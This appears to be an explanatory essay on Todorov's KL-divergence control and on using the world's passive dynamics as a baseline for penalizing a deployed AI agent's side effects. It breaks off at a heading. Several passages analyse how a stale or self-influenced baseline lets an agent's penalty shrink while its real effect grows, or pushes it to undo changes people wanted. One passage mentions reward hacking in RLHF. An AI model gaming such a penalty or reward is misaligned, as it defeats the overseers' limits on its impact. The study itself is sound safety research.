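# The uncontrolled world as a baseline for deployed AI agents

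## The world without the agent as a reference for control

The passive dynamics of a system are the way it moves when no controller acts on it. For example, a ball rolls downhill and a hot room cools. Engineers use this motion as a starting point for design. One branch of control theory also uses it as a reference, penalizing a controller for the difference between how the system moves under its control and how it would have moved alone. Emanuel Todorov, a researcher in control theory and neuroscience, gave this idea a precise and unusually tractable form in two papers, published in 2006 and 2009. The idea is relevant to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting over many steps, because the people who deploy an agent need to know which changes it caused and may want to discourage those the task does not require.

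*Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, by Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), describes machines made of solid parts and joints that walk stably down a slope by themselves, with no motor or controller. These walkers cannot cross level ground, so the team built three robots on the same principle, with small power sources in place of gravity. According to Machine Design's *They walk like men*, the Cornell University robot uses about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a human walker, while Cornell researchers estimate that Honda's Asimo, which controls every joint angle at all times, uses at least ten times as much as a human.

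### States, transitions and KL divergence

A state x describes the system at one moment in as much detail as the problem needs, such as the angle and speed of a leg or the square a robot occupies on a grid. Todorov's passive dynamics are transition probabilities p(x′|x), which give the chance that state x is followed by state x′ if the controller does nothing. They are probabilities because real systems are noisy. A walker on a bumpy slope, for example, may end its next step in any of several positions.

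To price control, one needs a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Todorov uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If u(x′|x) is the probability of reaching x′ with the controller at work, then

KL(u ‖ p) = Σ u(x′|x) log [ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ]

where the sum runs over all next states x′. The divergence is zero when u and p match exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Note that the order matters: KL(u ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ u) generally differ, and KL(u ‖ p) becomes infinite if u gives any chance to a state that p rules out.

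### Todorov's formulation

In an ordinary control problem the agent picks from a list of actions, such as "left" and "right", and each action brings its own transition probabilities. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, dropped the list and let the agent choose the next-state probabilities directly. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the fuller treatment. At each step the agent pays

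q(x) + KL(u ‖ p)

The state cost q(x) can be any function, and it encodes what the agent should achieve or avoid. The KL term is the control cost. u(x′|x) must be zero wherever p(x′|x) is zero, which keeps the divergence finite and stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal. Without the control cost, the problem would be trivial. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that the agent would then put all its probability on the state with the lowest cost.

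A good choice of u has to count future costs as well. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x until the agent reaches a goal state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic consistency condition of optimal control:

v(x) = min over u of { q(x) + KL(u ‖ p) + E_u[v(x′)] }

Here E_u is the average over next states drawn from u. Now define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the expected future cost is small. Since v = −log z, the two terms that depend on u merge:

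KL(u ‖ p) + E_u[v(x′)] = E_u[ log ( u(x′|x) / ( p(x′|x) z(x′) ) ) ]

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between u and the product pz, except that pz does not sum to one. Call its sum G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′) and divide by it. The expression becomes

−log G(x) + KL( u ‖ pz/G )

The agent's choice affects only the second term, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. The optimal rule is therefore

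u∗(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x)

In words, the best controlled world is the passive world with each transition reweighted by the desirability of the state it leads to. Putting this rule back into the Bellman equation gives v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or, after taking exponentials,

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The construction is attractive mainly because this last equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it once as a set of simultaneous equations. According to Todorov, this takes as much computation as half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a plan and improving it.

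Unrolling the equation from one step to the next gives a second form of the answer, which matters more for using p as a baseline. The desirability z(x) equals the average of exp(−total state cost) over paths that start at x and follow the passive dynamics. One could therefore find the optimal controller by watching the system run many times with nobody in control. Todorov's Z-learning algorithm does roughly this, using samples and no model of p. But once the agent starts to act, its samples no longer come from the passive dynamics, and Todorov notes that correcting for this requires a model of p. A deployed agent is normally in this position, because its records come from a world it already steers.

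### A fair coin

Todorov's smallest example is a coin toss. Under the passive dynamics the coin is fair, and the agent acts by biasing it. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. Tosses are independent, so the agent can ignore future tosses, and the desirabilities are exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for heads and exp(0) = 1 for tails. The optimal probability of heads is (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.27.

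| Choice | Chance of heads | Expected state cost | Control cost (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best bias | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Force tails | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agent could force tails, but that would cost more than leaving the coin alone. For each unit of probability moved from heads to tails, the expected cost of heads falls by 1, while the cost of control rises by the logarithm of the current odds of tails against heads. This logarithm grows as heads becomes less likely, from 0 for a fair coin to 1 at the best bias and 4.6 when heads has a probability of one in a hundred.

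Todorov also interprets the control cost as a payment. Before each transition, the agent sets a price, log(u/p), for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if the price is negative. At the best bias, the agent pays 0.38 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent collects 0.62 but incurs a state cost of 1, so its total cost is also 0.38.

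This control cost has an upper limit. Forcing a fair coin to land tails costs log 2, or 0.69 nats, however bad heads may be. If heads cost 10 instead of 1, the agent would push the chance of heads below one in 20,000. More generally, Todorov shows that the control cost of a step can never exceed minus the logarithm of the smallest non-zero passive probability. A large enough stake will therefore outweigh the control cost, and only transitions with a passive probability of exactly zero are ruled out.

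### Continuous motion and the price of a push

For systems that move continuously, Todorov writes the dynamics as

dx = a(x)dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω)

with a cost per unit of time of q(x) + u²/(2σ²). The term a(x)dt is the motion that happens anyway. The symbol ω stands for Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and σ for its strength. The control u is now a push instead of a set of probabilities, and B(x) converts both the push and the jitter into changes of state. Take a point mass with a position and a velocity. Its velocity carries its position along unaided, while the push and the jitter are both outside forces that change the velocity, the less so the heavier the mass.

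The quadratic penalty is the same KL divergence as in the coin example. Over a short time h, the passive dynamics spread the next state in a bell curve around x + h·a(x). A push moves the centre of the curve by h·B(x)u without changing its width, and the divergence between the curves with and without the push is h·u²/(2σ²). The agent has less freedom here than with the coin because it can only shift the distribution, not reshape it.

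Because σ² is in the denominator, the penalty for control falls as the world gets noisier. A small shift is harder to detect in a wide bell curve than in a narrow one. A push of size 1 incurs a penalty of 50 per unit of time when σ is 0.1, 0.5 when σ is 1, and 0.005 when σ is 10.

Control engineers have a reason to link the penalty on control to the noise. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010) argue in *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning* that a strongly disturbed system needs strong control to bring it back, so control there should be penalized less. *Nonlinear stochastic receding horizon control* (2015) makes the related point that the link steers effort towards the directions in which noise may cause trouble. This seems sensible for a robot arm, but it is harder to defend as a measure of an agent's effect on the world. A hard push on a volatile quantity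 gets a small penalty even if many people depend on that quantity, and a slight correction to a steady one gets a large penalty even if everyone would welcome it. Todorov counts the link among the limits of the framework and suggests raising the state costs, which partly compensates.

A more serious limit, in Todorov's view, is that noise and control must act on the same parts of the state, so the model cannot represent disturbances to parts the agent cannot control. Recent work in this line, such as *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026), still requires this.

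*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) shows that the control penalties for the separate steps add up to the KL divergence between whole trajectories with control and without it. This total reflects how improbable the controlled trajectories would have been in the uncontrolled world. It does not measure how far apart the outcomes lie, or how much the difference matters to anyone. For example, if the agent pushes the point mass with a force of 1 for one unit of time, with σ at 1, the penalty is half a nat. The mass then coasts, on average ever further from where it would have been, but the agent incurs no further penalty, because p(x′|x) starts from the present state, which includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

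### Where the passive dynamics come from

For a point mass, a(x) and σ are physical quantities that someone can measure. For discrete problems, however, Todorov writes that the passive dynamics "will usbe defined as a random walk", a process that moves to each neighbouring state with equal probability. The modeller chooses this definition, and a system in one of Todorov's grid worlds would not necessarily move at random if someone switched the controller off.

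Kappen and colleagues accept as uncontrolled dynamics any process in which the next state depends only on the present one and physically impossible moves have zero probability. In their task of piling blocks into a tower, the uncontrolled process picks a location at random and then moves a block one place left, one place right or nowhere, with equal chances. Real blocks stay where they are, but the modeller has to invent some motion for them, because if the uncontrolled process kept them still, every actual move would have a passive probability of zero and the agent could never lift a block.

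Todorov also gives a method for approximating ordinary problems, in which the agent chooses from a list of actions. The method solves for the passive dynamics p and state costs q that reproduce the costs of the original actions, so p is a by-product of the fit and need not describe the world without the agent. In a test on a grid world with random costs, the resulting values closely tracked the exact ones (R² = 0.986).

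None of this is a problem if the aim is fast computation. But if the penalty is meant to measure an agent's effect on the world, an invented p makes it measure the wrong thing, and even a correctly measured p can go out of date.

### Three meanings of "baseline"

The same equations serve for three different baselines, which makes them easy to confuse.

One baseline is the physics of the controlled body. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) gives the example of a rocket in a gravitational field, which burns fuel to change the path it would otherwise follow. The swing of a walker's legs is another example. Engineers can often calculate such a baseline from mechanics and check it on a test bench.

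Weather, prices, other people's decisions, and other programs also change without the agent. No law of mechanics predicts these changes, and the agent's own actions may already have affected the data someone would use to estimate them.

A default policy, by contrast, consists of the agent's own habits. Piray and Daw use one to model the brain. Their model penalizes a person for departing from a default pattern of choice, which helps explain why habits are hard to override. The arithmetic is the same, and in their two-option example the best policy picks the better option with probability 0.73, matching the figure for tails in Todorov's coin toss. The tutorial *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) mixes the two vocabularies. It introduces a "base policy" and then defines the control cost in terms of the transition dynamics with and without the controller. Developers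 also use a default policy when they fine-tune a language model under a KL penalty that holds it close to an earlier version of itself.

An agent can follow its default policy and still change the world a great deal if that policy is disruptive. The baseline for its effects therefore has to be the world without the agent's control, which changes only through physics and the drift of the surroundings.

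### Why charge an AI agent this way

One answer, given by Braun, Ortega and colleagues in *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, is that the KL term represents the resources the agent uses to process information. A decision-maker with limited resources weighs the gain from a better choice against the resources needed to move away from its default probabilities. It picks the best option when the resources needed are negligible and stays with the default when they far outweigh the gain.

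For a deployed AI agent, the more pressing reason to penalize departures from the passive dynamics is the agent's effect on the world around it. Its designers can include in the state cost only the things they thought of. A scheduling agent whose state cost covers only late meetings has no reason to leave other people's appointments alone. The penalty gives it a reason without anybody having to list the appointments, provided that p describes what would have happened to them without the agent. The penalty applies equally to welcome and harmful changes, so the designers must still make the state cost large enough for the benefit of the changes they want to outweigh it.

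## A biased coin and a wearing machine: what an outdated baseline does

Leaving something alone often means letting it change. Todorov gives the example of a machine that wears out. Its condition is a whole number from 1 (best) to 100 (worst), and at each of 50 time steps the owner pays 0.02 times that number to run it. Without repairs, the machine has a 0.9 chance at each step of staying the same or getting worse by up to 8 places, with all nine outcomes equally likely. It has a 0.1 chance of improving by 1 to 9 places, also equally likely. On average the machine loses 3.1 places per step, so a new, unrepaired one is close to the worst condition after just over 30 steps.

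At each step the owner can buy up to 9 units of repair at 0.1 each. Each unit shifts the whole probability distribution one place towards the good end, and any probability pushed past that end wraps around to the other. In the middle of the scale, a unit improves the expected condition by 0.8 of a place, so about four units per step keep the machine's condition steady. Each unit saves 0.016 in running costs at every later step, so it pays for itself after seven steps.

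Todorov converts this problem into the KL form with the same fitting method he used for the grid world with random costs. Across 5,000 combinations of condition and time, the approximate future costs closely match the exact ones (R² = 0.993). The repair policy derived from the approximation performs 0.9% worse than the optimal policy, while a random policy performs 64% worse.

However, the passive dynamics in this fit cannot be the machine's actual decay. Each unit of repair raises the chance of one condition from 1/90 to 1/10 and lowers the chance of another from 1/10 to 1/90. Relative to the decay, this change has a KL divergence of (1/10 − 1/90) log 9, or 0.195 nats, but the owner's cost is 0.1. To use the decay as the baseline, one can multiply every cost in the problem by 1.95, which does not change the best policy. The KL divergence then matches the cost of every level of repair, at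 least away from the ends of the scale.

The sensible baseline for an agent's effect on the machine is how the machine would decay without the agent. Suppose an agent keeps the condition at around 50 by buying four units of repair per step. The agent seems to have no effect if the baseline is the machine's earlier condition, but it departs from the passive dynamics of decay by 0.78 nats per step.

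Now suppose a better lubricant slows the wear by as much as four units of repair would, and nobody updates the baseline. An agent that buys no repairs will still incur a penalty of 0.78 nats per step for the improvement the lubricant caused. This baseline is stale because the world has drifted since it was set.

### When the coin drifts

The consequences are easier to work out for a coin. Suppose that Todorov's fair coin, for which the agent's best choice was a 0.27 chance of heads, slowly bends until it lands heads 80% of the time when nobody interferes. Todorov does not consider this case, but the figures below follow from the same equations. They are per toss and rounded separately.

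| What the agent does | Chance of heads | Control cost, old baseline | Control cost, current baseline | State cost plus current control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best choice under the old baseline | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Best choice under the current baseline | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

Under the old baseline, an idle agent pays 0.19 nats per toss for drift that it did not cause.

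An agent that sets the probabilities directly will still aim for 0.27, because nothing in its calculation has changed. It still calculates a control cost of 0.11 nats, but moving the coin from 0.80 to 0.27 is now a departure of 0.65 nats. With the true control cost, its total is 0.92, so it would have done better to leave the coin alone, for a total of 0.80. With a current baseline, it would lower the probability of heads only to 0.60.

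The old baseline gives the agent a reason to act even if it has no goal. With no state cost, an agent with a current baseline leaves the coin alone. An agent with the fair-coin baseline can reduce its control cost from 0.19 nats to zero by pushing the coin back to 50% heads, although this departs by 0.22 nats per toss from what the coin would do by itself. The penalty, which designers added to discourage interference, therefore causes the agent to interfere. This matters most when people wanted the change. If colleagues move their weekly meeting from Monday to Tuesday, a scheduling agent with last month's baseline has a reason to move it back.

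### Agents that reweight the odds

Some agents influence outcomes without fixing their probabilities. In the 2006 version of the framework, Todorov describes control as multiplying each passive probability by a factor, with the new probabilities still summing to one. The agent makes good states more likely, but how the system reaches them depends on the system's own dynamics. A discount works roughly like this, since it makes each purchase more likely but the number of sales still depends on demand. By contrast, a program that overwrites a setting fixes the outcome itself.

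For the coin, the factors before rescaling are 0.37 for heads and 1 for tails. If the coin has drifted to 80% heads, these factors lower that to 60%, which is the right answer even if the agent never noticed the drift.

The coin is a special case, though, because its tosses are independent and so the desirabilities do not depend on the passive dynamics. In most problems the desirabilities do depend on them, because z(x) averages over everything that could happen after x under the passive dynamics.

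In a game with two coins, heads on the first coin carries a penalty of 1 and ends the game. Tails carries no penalty and leads to a toss of the second coin, where heads again carries a penalty of 1. If both coins are fair, the desirability of tails on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.68, and the agent's best choice for that toss is a 0.35 chance of heads. If the second coin drifts to 80% heads, the desirability of tails falls to 0.49 and the best choice rises to 0.43. An agent that still uses the old desirabilities stays at 0.35, so it steers too strongly toward a second toss that has become less desirable. In a longer task, such as looking after the machine for 50 steps, errors like this can build up over the remaining steps.

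### When the agent's own effects enter the baseline

Repeatedly re-estimating an outdated baseline from recent data goes wrong if the agent is already steering the world that the data come from. Suppose the coin stays fair throughout, but after each toss the agent takes the chance of heads it has just produced as the new passive chance. It then picks the best bias again.

| Toss | Assumed passive chance of heads | Chance the agent chooses | Control cost it pays (nats) | Departure from a fair coin (nats) |
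|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The agent's penalty shrinks with each toss while its real effect grows. The four penalties total 0.22 nats, but the fourth toss alone departs from a fair coin by 0.60 nats, and the four tosses together by 1.54. If the agent continues this way indefinitely, heads almost disappears and the total penalty never exceeds 0.23 nats. With the fair-coin baseline, the penalty would then be 0.69 nats on every toss.

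Each round multiplies the odds of heads by exp(−1), so four rounds give the same result as one round with a quarter of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for language models, where the reference is a default policy, not a baseline for the world. If training resets the reference to the current model in each round, and each round reaches its optimum, then i rounds reach the same optimum as training against one fixed reference with the penalty divided by i.

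Developers of language models sometimes reset the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate training, so that the model barely changes any more, and periodically resets the reference so the model can keep improving. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference. Weakening the penalty alone did not match the result with resets, so the path training takes matters as well as its theoretical optimum.

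These developers want the model to move, and use the penalty mainly to keep training stable. For a penalty meant to limit an agent's effect on the world, resets defeat the purpose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in this kind of training, warns that refreshing the reference changes what the KL divergence means. It describes training runs in which the reward keeps rising while performance on a separate test falls. The divergence from the original model also climbs in these runs, which can warn developers of the problem. The guide prefers to keep that reference fixed and either strengthen the penalty or stop earlier. In the coin example, the divergence from the fixed reference climbs from 0.11 to 0.60 nats, while the divergence from the moving one falls from 0.11 to 0.01.

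Limiting the size of each update does not solve the problem either. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan et al., 2026) accepts a new reference only if it scores better than the current one and the estimated KL divergence between them stays within a budget. This prevents sudden jumps, but a budget of 0.12 nats per update would allow every step in the table above, because each update is measured from the previous one.

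The baseline is accurate only if the agent's effect is removed from the data. An agent that reweights probabilities can do this if it knows its own factors. With the bent coin, it sees heads in about 60% of tosses, which is odds of 1.47 to 1. Dividing by its factor of 0.37 gives about 4 to 1, the 80% that the coin would show without the agent. An agent that sets the probabilities learns nothing about the coin from its own tosses, because they land heads 27% of the time however much the coin has bent. It has to leave the coin alone occasionally and record the results. Neither method removes the effects of other agents acting on the same coin.

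### How much history to use

Even with clean records, someone has to decide how far back to look. An estimate from the last few tosses is noisy, while an estimate from many tosses lags behind the drift. Suppose the chance of heads has been rising by 0.0001 per toss and has now reached 0.5. An average over n tosses has a random error of about 0.5/√n, and it lags the current chance of heads by 0.0001 × n/2. The last column gives the average charge to an agent that does nothing, which would be zero with a perfect baseline.

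| Tosses in the window | Random error | Lag | Typical total error | Idle agent's charge per toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 370 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.021 |

The best window in this case is about 370 tosses. If the coin drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 80 tosses, and the typical error rises from 0.032 to 0.069. An agent that leaves the coin alone on only one toss in ten faces the same problem, because the coin drifts ten times as far between clean observations.

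In general, the smallest achievable error grows with the cube root of the speed of drift. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), which studies software agents that reuse learned skills on changing websites, gives a theoretical bound with the same cube root. Its idealized agent estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a sliding window of recent episodes. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for each episode. Over K episodes with a total amount of change V, the regret grows at most in proportion to K^(2/3) (V+1)^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. But the guarantee assumes that someone sets the window in advance knowing V, which nobody knows for a live website.

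Any fixed window handles sudden changes less well. If the coin jumps from 50% to 80% heads, a window of 370 tosses will include tosses from before the jump until another 370 have been made. Over those tosses, an idle agent accumulates a penalty of about 25 nats.

The amount of data needed also grows with the number of possible outcomes. With k outcomes and n observations, random error alone gives an idle agent a penalty of roughly (k − 1)/(2n) nats per step. From most of its conditions the machine has 18 possible next conditions, so reducing this penalty to 0.01 nats takes about 850 observations in each of its hundred conditions. By the time anyone has collected that much data, the machine may well wear differently.

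### Events that the old baseline excludes

Some changes have zero probability under the old baseline. For example, the machine's passive dynamics allow it to lose at most 8 places in one step. Suppose the owner fits a new part that occasionally fails and sets the machine back 12 places.

Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, consider it useful that excluded transitions have infinite control cost, because this rules out impossible moves. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) has the same condition for policies. Only policies that stay within what the reference policy allows have a finite value.

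The property is harmful when the baseline is stale. An idle agent receives an infinite penalty for a failure it did not cause. If the agent can prevent the failure, it will accept any finite loss to do so, and it would also do this to prevent a harmless or welcome novelty. If it cannot, every option carries an infinite penalty, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

The usual repair is to replace each zero with a small number, as Todorov does where zeros interfere with the fitting method. Chen and colleagues similarly require a reference that gives every available action some chance. The penalty then depends a good deal on how small the number is. Suppose the new part fails on 1% of steps. An idle agent's penalty is 0.014 nats per step if the baseline gives this failure a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.082 if the probability is one in a million.

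One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to count each possible outcome once more than it occurred. After 370 tosses in which a coin never landed on its edge, the estimated chance of that outcome is 1 in 373, and an agent that forced it would incur a penalty of log 373, or 5.9 nats. This works only for outcomes that someone has listed as possible.

### Drift in the theory of KL control

If the drift is predictable, Todorov's framework can already deal with it. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the 2006 paper gives the equation

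z(t) = G(t) P(t) z(t+1)

Here P(t) is the table of passive probabilities at step t, and G(t) contains the exponentials of the negative state costs. A computer starts from the final costs and works backwards, using each step's passive dynamics in turn. In the two-coin game, an agent that knows the second coin will have drifted to 80% heads by its toss can choose the correct 0.43 for the first coin. But the agent needs a forecast of P(t) for every remaining step.

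Online learning, in which an agent adapts as it acts, doesn't require a forecast, but research on it has mostly dealt with changing costs. In the problem that Guan and colleagues study, the state costs can change arbitrarily at every step, and the agent learns each cost only after it has acted. Its regret is the difference between its total cost and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Their agent divides time into increasingly long phases, and in each phase it follows Todorov's optimal rule for the average of the state costs from earlier phases. Over T steps, its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4).

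In *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Neu and Gómez (2017) update the rule at every step and prove that the regret then grows only as log² T. Ignoring constants, that is 85 instead of 1,000 for T = 10,000. One constant depends on the logarithm of the smallest non-zero passive probability, so replacing zeros with tiny numbers also weakens the guarantee somewhat.

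Both results keep the passive dynamics fixed, and Neu and Gómez stress that their learner "fully knows" them. Guan and colleagues allow that the passive dynamics may be wrong. In one of their examples, an agent chases a moving target and uses the passive dynamics as its prior model of how the target moves, which they call a "potentially faulty model of the targets". In their simulation, on a network of 564 locations, the target's transition probabilities differ from the agent's passive dynamics, but the regret still grows more slowly than time over 1,000 steps.

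An agent can still have low regret with a badly outdated baseline, because its control costs and those of the policy it is compared with are both measured relative to the same p. The agent that holds the bent coin at 27% heads has no regret by this measure, since no policy does better under the fair-coin baseline. But under the current baseline, its cost per toss is 0.22 higher than necessary.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions, but not all at once. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) allows unknown dynamics to change between episodes, but its agent maximizes an ordinary reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses a KL penalty but assumes a known reference policy. Chen and colleagues combine a KL penalty with drifting transitions, but they penalize departures from a fixed policy.

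Jeon and colleagues come closest to analysing a moving baseline. In their theoretical model, the value of each action drifts, the reference changes over time, and the regret splits into learning errors and a bias due to the reference. But the reference is again a policy that the agent's own training produces. None of these papers provides the guarantee a deployed agent would need, which must hold when the passive dynamics drift because of outside causes and the agent estimates them from records it has influenced.

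## A car in wind and rain: separating the agent's effects from nature's

An agent that re-estimates its baseline from a world it already steers has to separate its own effects from other changes. Todorov's equations do not make this distinction. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, describe noise and control as interchangeable, meaning that the controller can bring about exactly the outcomes that could also happen by chance, however rarely. It makes sense that an agent cannot do what the passive dynamics rule out, but few real agents can bring about everything that could happen by chance.

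Todorov's car-on-a-hill problem satisfies the condition. A driver has to stop almost completely near the top of a hill while keeping time and control effort low. The state is the car's position and speed. Gravity, friction, the driver's push and a random jitter all change the speed, and the push and the jitter enter the equation in the same place. A gust that pushes the car along the road fits this model because the driver could produce the same effect with the accelerator or the brake.

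Todorov's model does not fit a car driving in rain. In *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, Bušić and Meyn (2018) add wind and rain to his car example and ask how this affects the optimal rule. Suppose the state also records whether the road is wet. The rule favours transitions to more desirable states, and a dry road is more desirable than a wet one, so the solution raises the chance that the rain stops. In their words, the control action "would modify the weather". Todorov had listed this limitation in 2009 and was already working on an extension.

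The error also makes the agent reckless. Suppose a driver takes either an exposed road or a sheltered one, while the wind independently turns out strong or calm. Without control, each road and each wind condition has a probability of one half. Only the combination of the exposed road and a strong wind carries a penalty, set at 10. The figures below follow from Todorov's equations and from Bušić and Meyn's correction to them.

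| Plan | Chance of exposed road | Chance of strong wind | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Todorov's rule, as calculated | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| The same choice of road in real wind | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Best choice of road alone | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Todorov's rule almost eliminates the combination of the exposed road and a strong wind, and gives each of the other three combinations a chance of about one third. Only one of those three has a strong wind, so the agent plans as if the wind were calm more often than it really is. It then takes the exposed road one time in three, and its loss is six times what it expected. An agent that knows it can choose only the road almost never takes the exposed one.

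### Holding nature fixed

Bušić and Meyn's repair starts by splitting the state into two parts, x = (x_u, x_n). The agent moves x_u, such as the position of the car. Nature moves x_n, such as the weather. The chance of the next state is then a product:

P(x′|x) = R(x_u′|x) · Q0(x_n′|x)

The agent chooses R, but Q0 stays fixed whatever the agent does. Without control, x_u follows a baseline R0, so the passive dynamics are R0 times Q0. The control cost is still the KL divergence between the controlled and the passive dynamics, but Q0 now appears in both and cancels:

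log [ R·Q0 / (R0·Q0) ] = log [ R / R0 ]

The agent therefore pays only KL(R ‖ R0), the charge for changing its own part of the state.

To choose R, the agent takes each possible x_u′ and averages the future cost v over everything nature might do next:

v̄(x_u′|x) = Σ Q0(x_n′|x) v(x_u′, x_n′)

The best rule reweights the agent's baseline by this average:

R∗(x_u′|x) ∝ R0(x_u′|x) exp(−v̄(x_u′|x))

The average cost is 5 on the exposed road and 0 on the sheltered one. The corresponding factors, exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 and exp(0) = 1, give the last row of the table.

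The split also fixes one problem with a stale baseline, which is that it penalizes an idle agent for nature's drift. An agent that sticks to R0 now receives no penalty, however the climate changes and whatever new kind of storm arrives. An outdated Q0 still distorts the agent's plans, because the average v̄ depends on Q0. The split also doesn't help with drift in the agent's own part. The bending coin is entirely in x_u, so an outdated R0 causes the same trouble as before.

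Bušić and Meyn give up the linear equation. In Todorov's version, the desirability of a state is proportional to an average of the desirabilities that may follow it. With the split, the agent averages the costs over nature's moves before taking the exponential of the negative cost, which gives a different number. If costs of 0 and 10 are equally likely, the average cost is 5, and the exponential of −5 is 0.007, but the average of the exponentials of 0 and −10 is 0.5. For tasks that run forever, Todorov's solution is an eigenvector, a list of desirabilities that is only rescaled when multiplied by the passive transition table, weighted by the state costs. A computer can find it in one standard calculation, but the split problem has no such shortcut.

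Bušić and Meyn replace it with a differential equation. They multiply the state cost by a weight ζ and start at ζ = 0, where the agent has no reason to act and the best rule is R0. They then raise ζ gradually, working out the best rule at each value from the current future costs. Next, they solve a set of linear equations for the expected state cost from each starting point under that rule, relative to a reference state. This is the rate at which the future costs change with ζ. The method requires solving many linear problems instead of one, but it also gives the best rule for every weight along the way, so a designer can see how much extra control each increase in ζ brings.

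Bušić and Meyn test the method on a drone that has to reach the corner of a 15-by-15 grid in shifting winds. The wind switches among five patterns, with a 5% chance of a change at each step, so there are 1,125 states. A standard laptop solved the problem for the whole range of weights in less than an hour. In the baseline, the drone drifts with the wind apart from small random movements, so letting the wind carry it adds no penalty. Far from the target, the drone seems to make little effort, and they think it is most likely waiting for a favorable wind.

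The calculation confirms that the drone does not affect the weather. The eigenvalues of a transition table describe how fast a system forgets its starting point. As the target becomes more important, most of them fall towards zero, but the three that are also eigenvalues of Q0 (1, 0.9655 and 0.9095) do not change.

R0 can be as much an invention as Todorov's random walks. Bušić and Meyn want the drone to stay at the target once it arrives, so they write a rule into R0 that cancels the wind there. A real drone without control would blow away, but the drone in the model can hover without penalty.

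### Influence that carries no charge

Q0(x_n′|x) depends on the whole state x, including the agent's part. This is sensible for the drone, because in many problems the surroundings respond to where the agent is. But it means the agent can influence x_n through x_u without being penalized for it.

Suppose a software agent can post a warning in a company's chat channel. Its posts belong to x_u, and the channel's 1,000 readers belong to x_n. If the agent's baseline chance of posting is 1%, posting with certainty incurs a penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Suppose also that each reader would log off with probability 0.1 without the warning and 0.9 with it. This is a change of 1.76 nats per reader, or about 1,760 nats in total. The agent's penalty is still 4.6 nats, and it would be the same if the channel had only one reader.

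Todorov's original cost has the same gap. Bušić and Meyn's split is an improvement because it stops the agent from planning to set the readers' behaviour directly, but it does not measure how the agent affects them by ordinary means.

A stricter definition of nature's part would exclude the readers, because they react to the post. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) requires the exogenous state to develop from its own past alone, independently of the agent's action and the agent's part of the state. Its standard example is a warehouse in which the stock is the agent's part and demand is exogenous. The weather meets this definition, but demand meets it only if empty shelves do not send customers elsewhere.

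But moving the readers into x_u does not help. The agent can choose any distribution as R, so the model would assume that the agent can pick what each reader does, subject to a penalty, which is the same problem the model had with the weather.

People who react to the agent therefore fit into neither part. They need a third, with a penalty for the difference between how they respond to the agent's actual behaviour and how they would have behaved without it. Calculating that penalty requires imagining what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as inaction baselines do.

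Other AI systems raise the same difficulty to varying degrees. A program that posts the exchange rate every hour is like the weather in that it doesn't react to the agent. A pricing bot that matches its competitors does react, and the method penalizes the agent for cutting its own price but not for the cut it provokes. A bot that learns from the agent's behaviour is harder still to handle, because its learning changes Q0, which the method holds fixed. The bot's developer may also replace it overnight for reasons unrelated to the agent.

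### Finding the split in data

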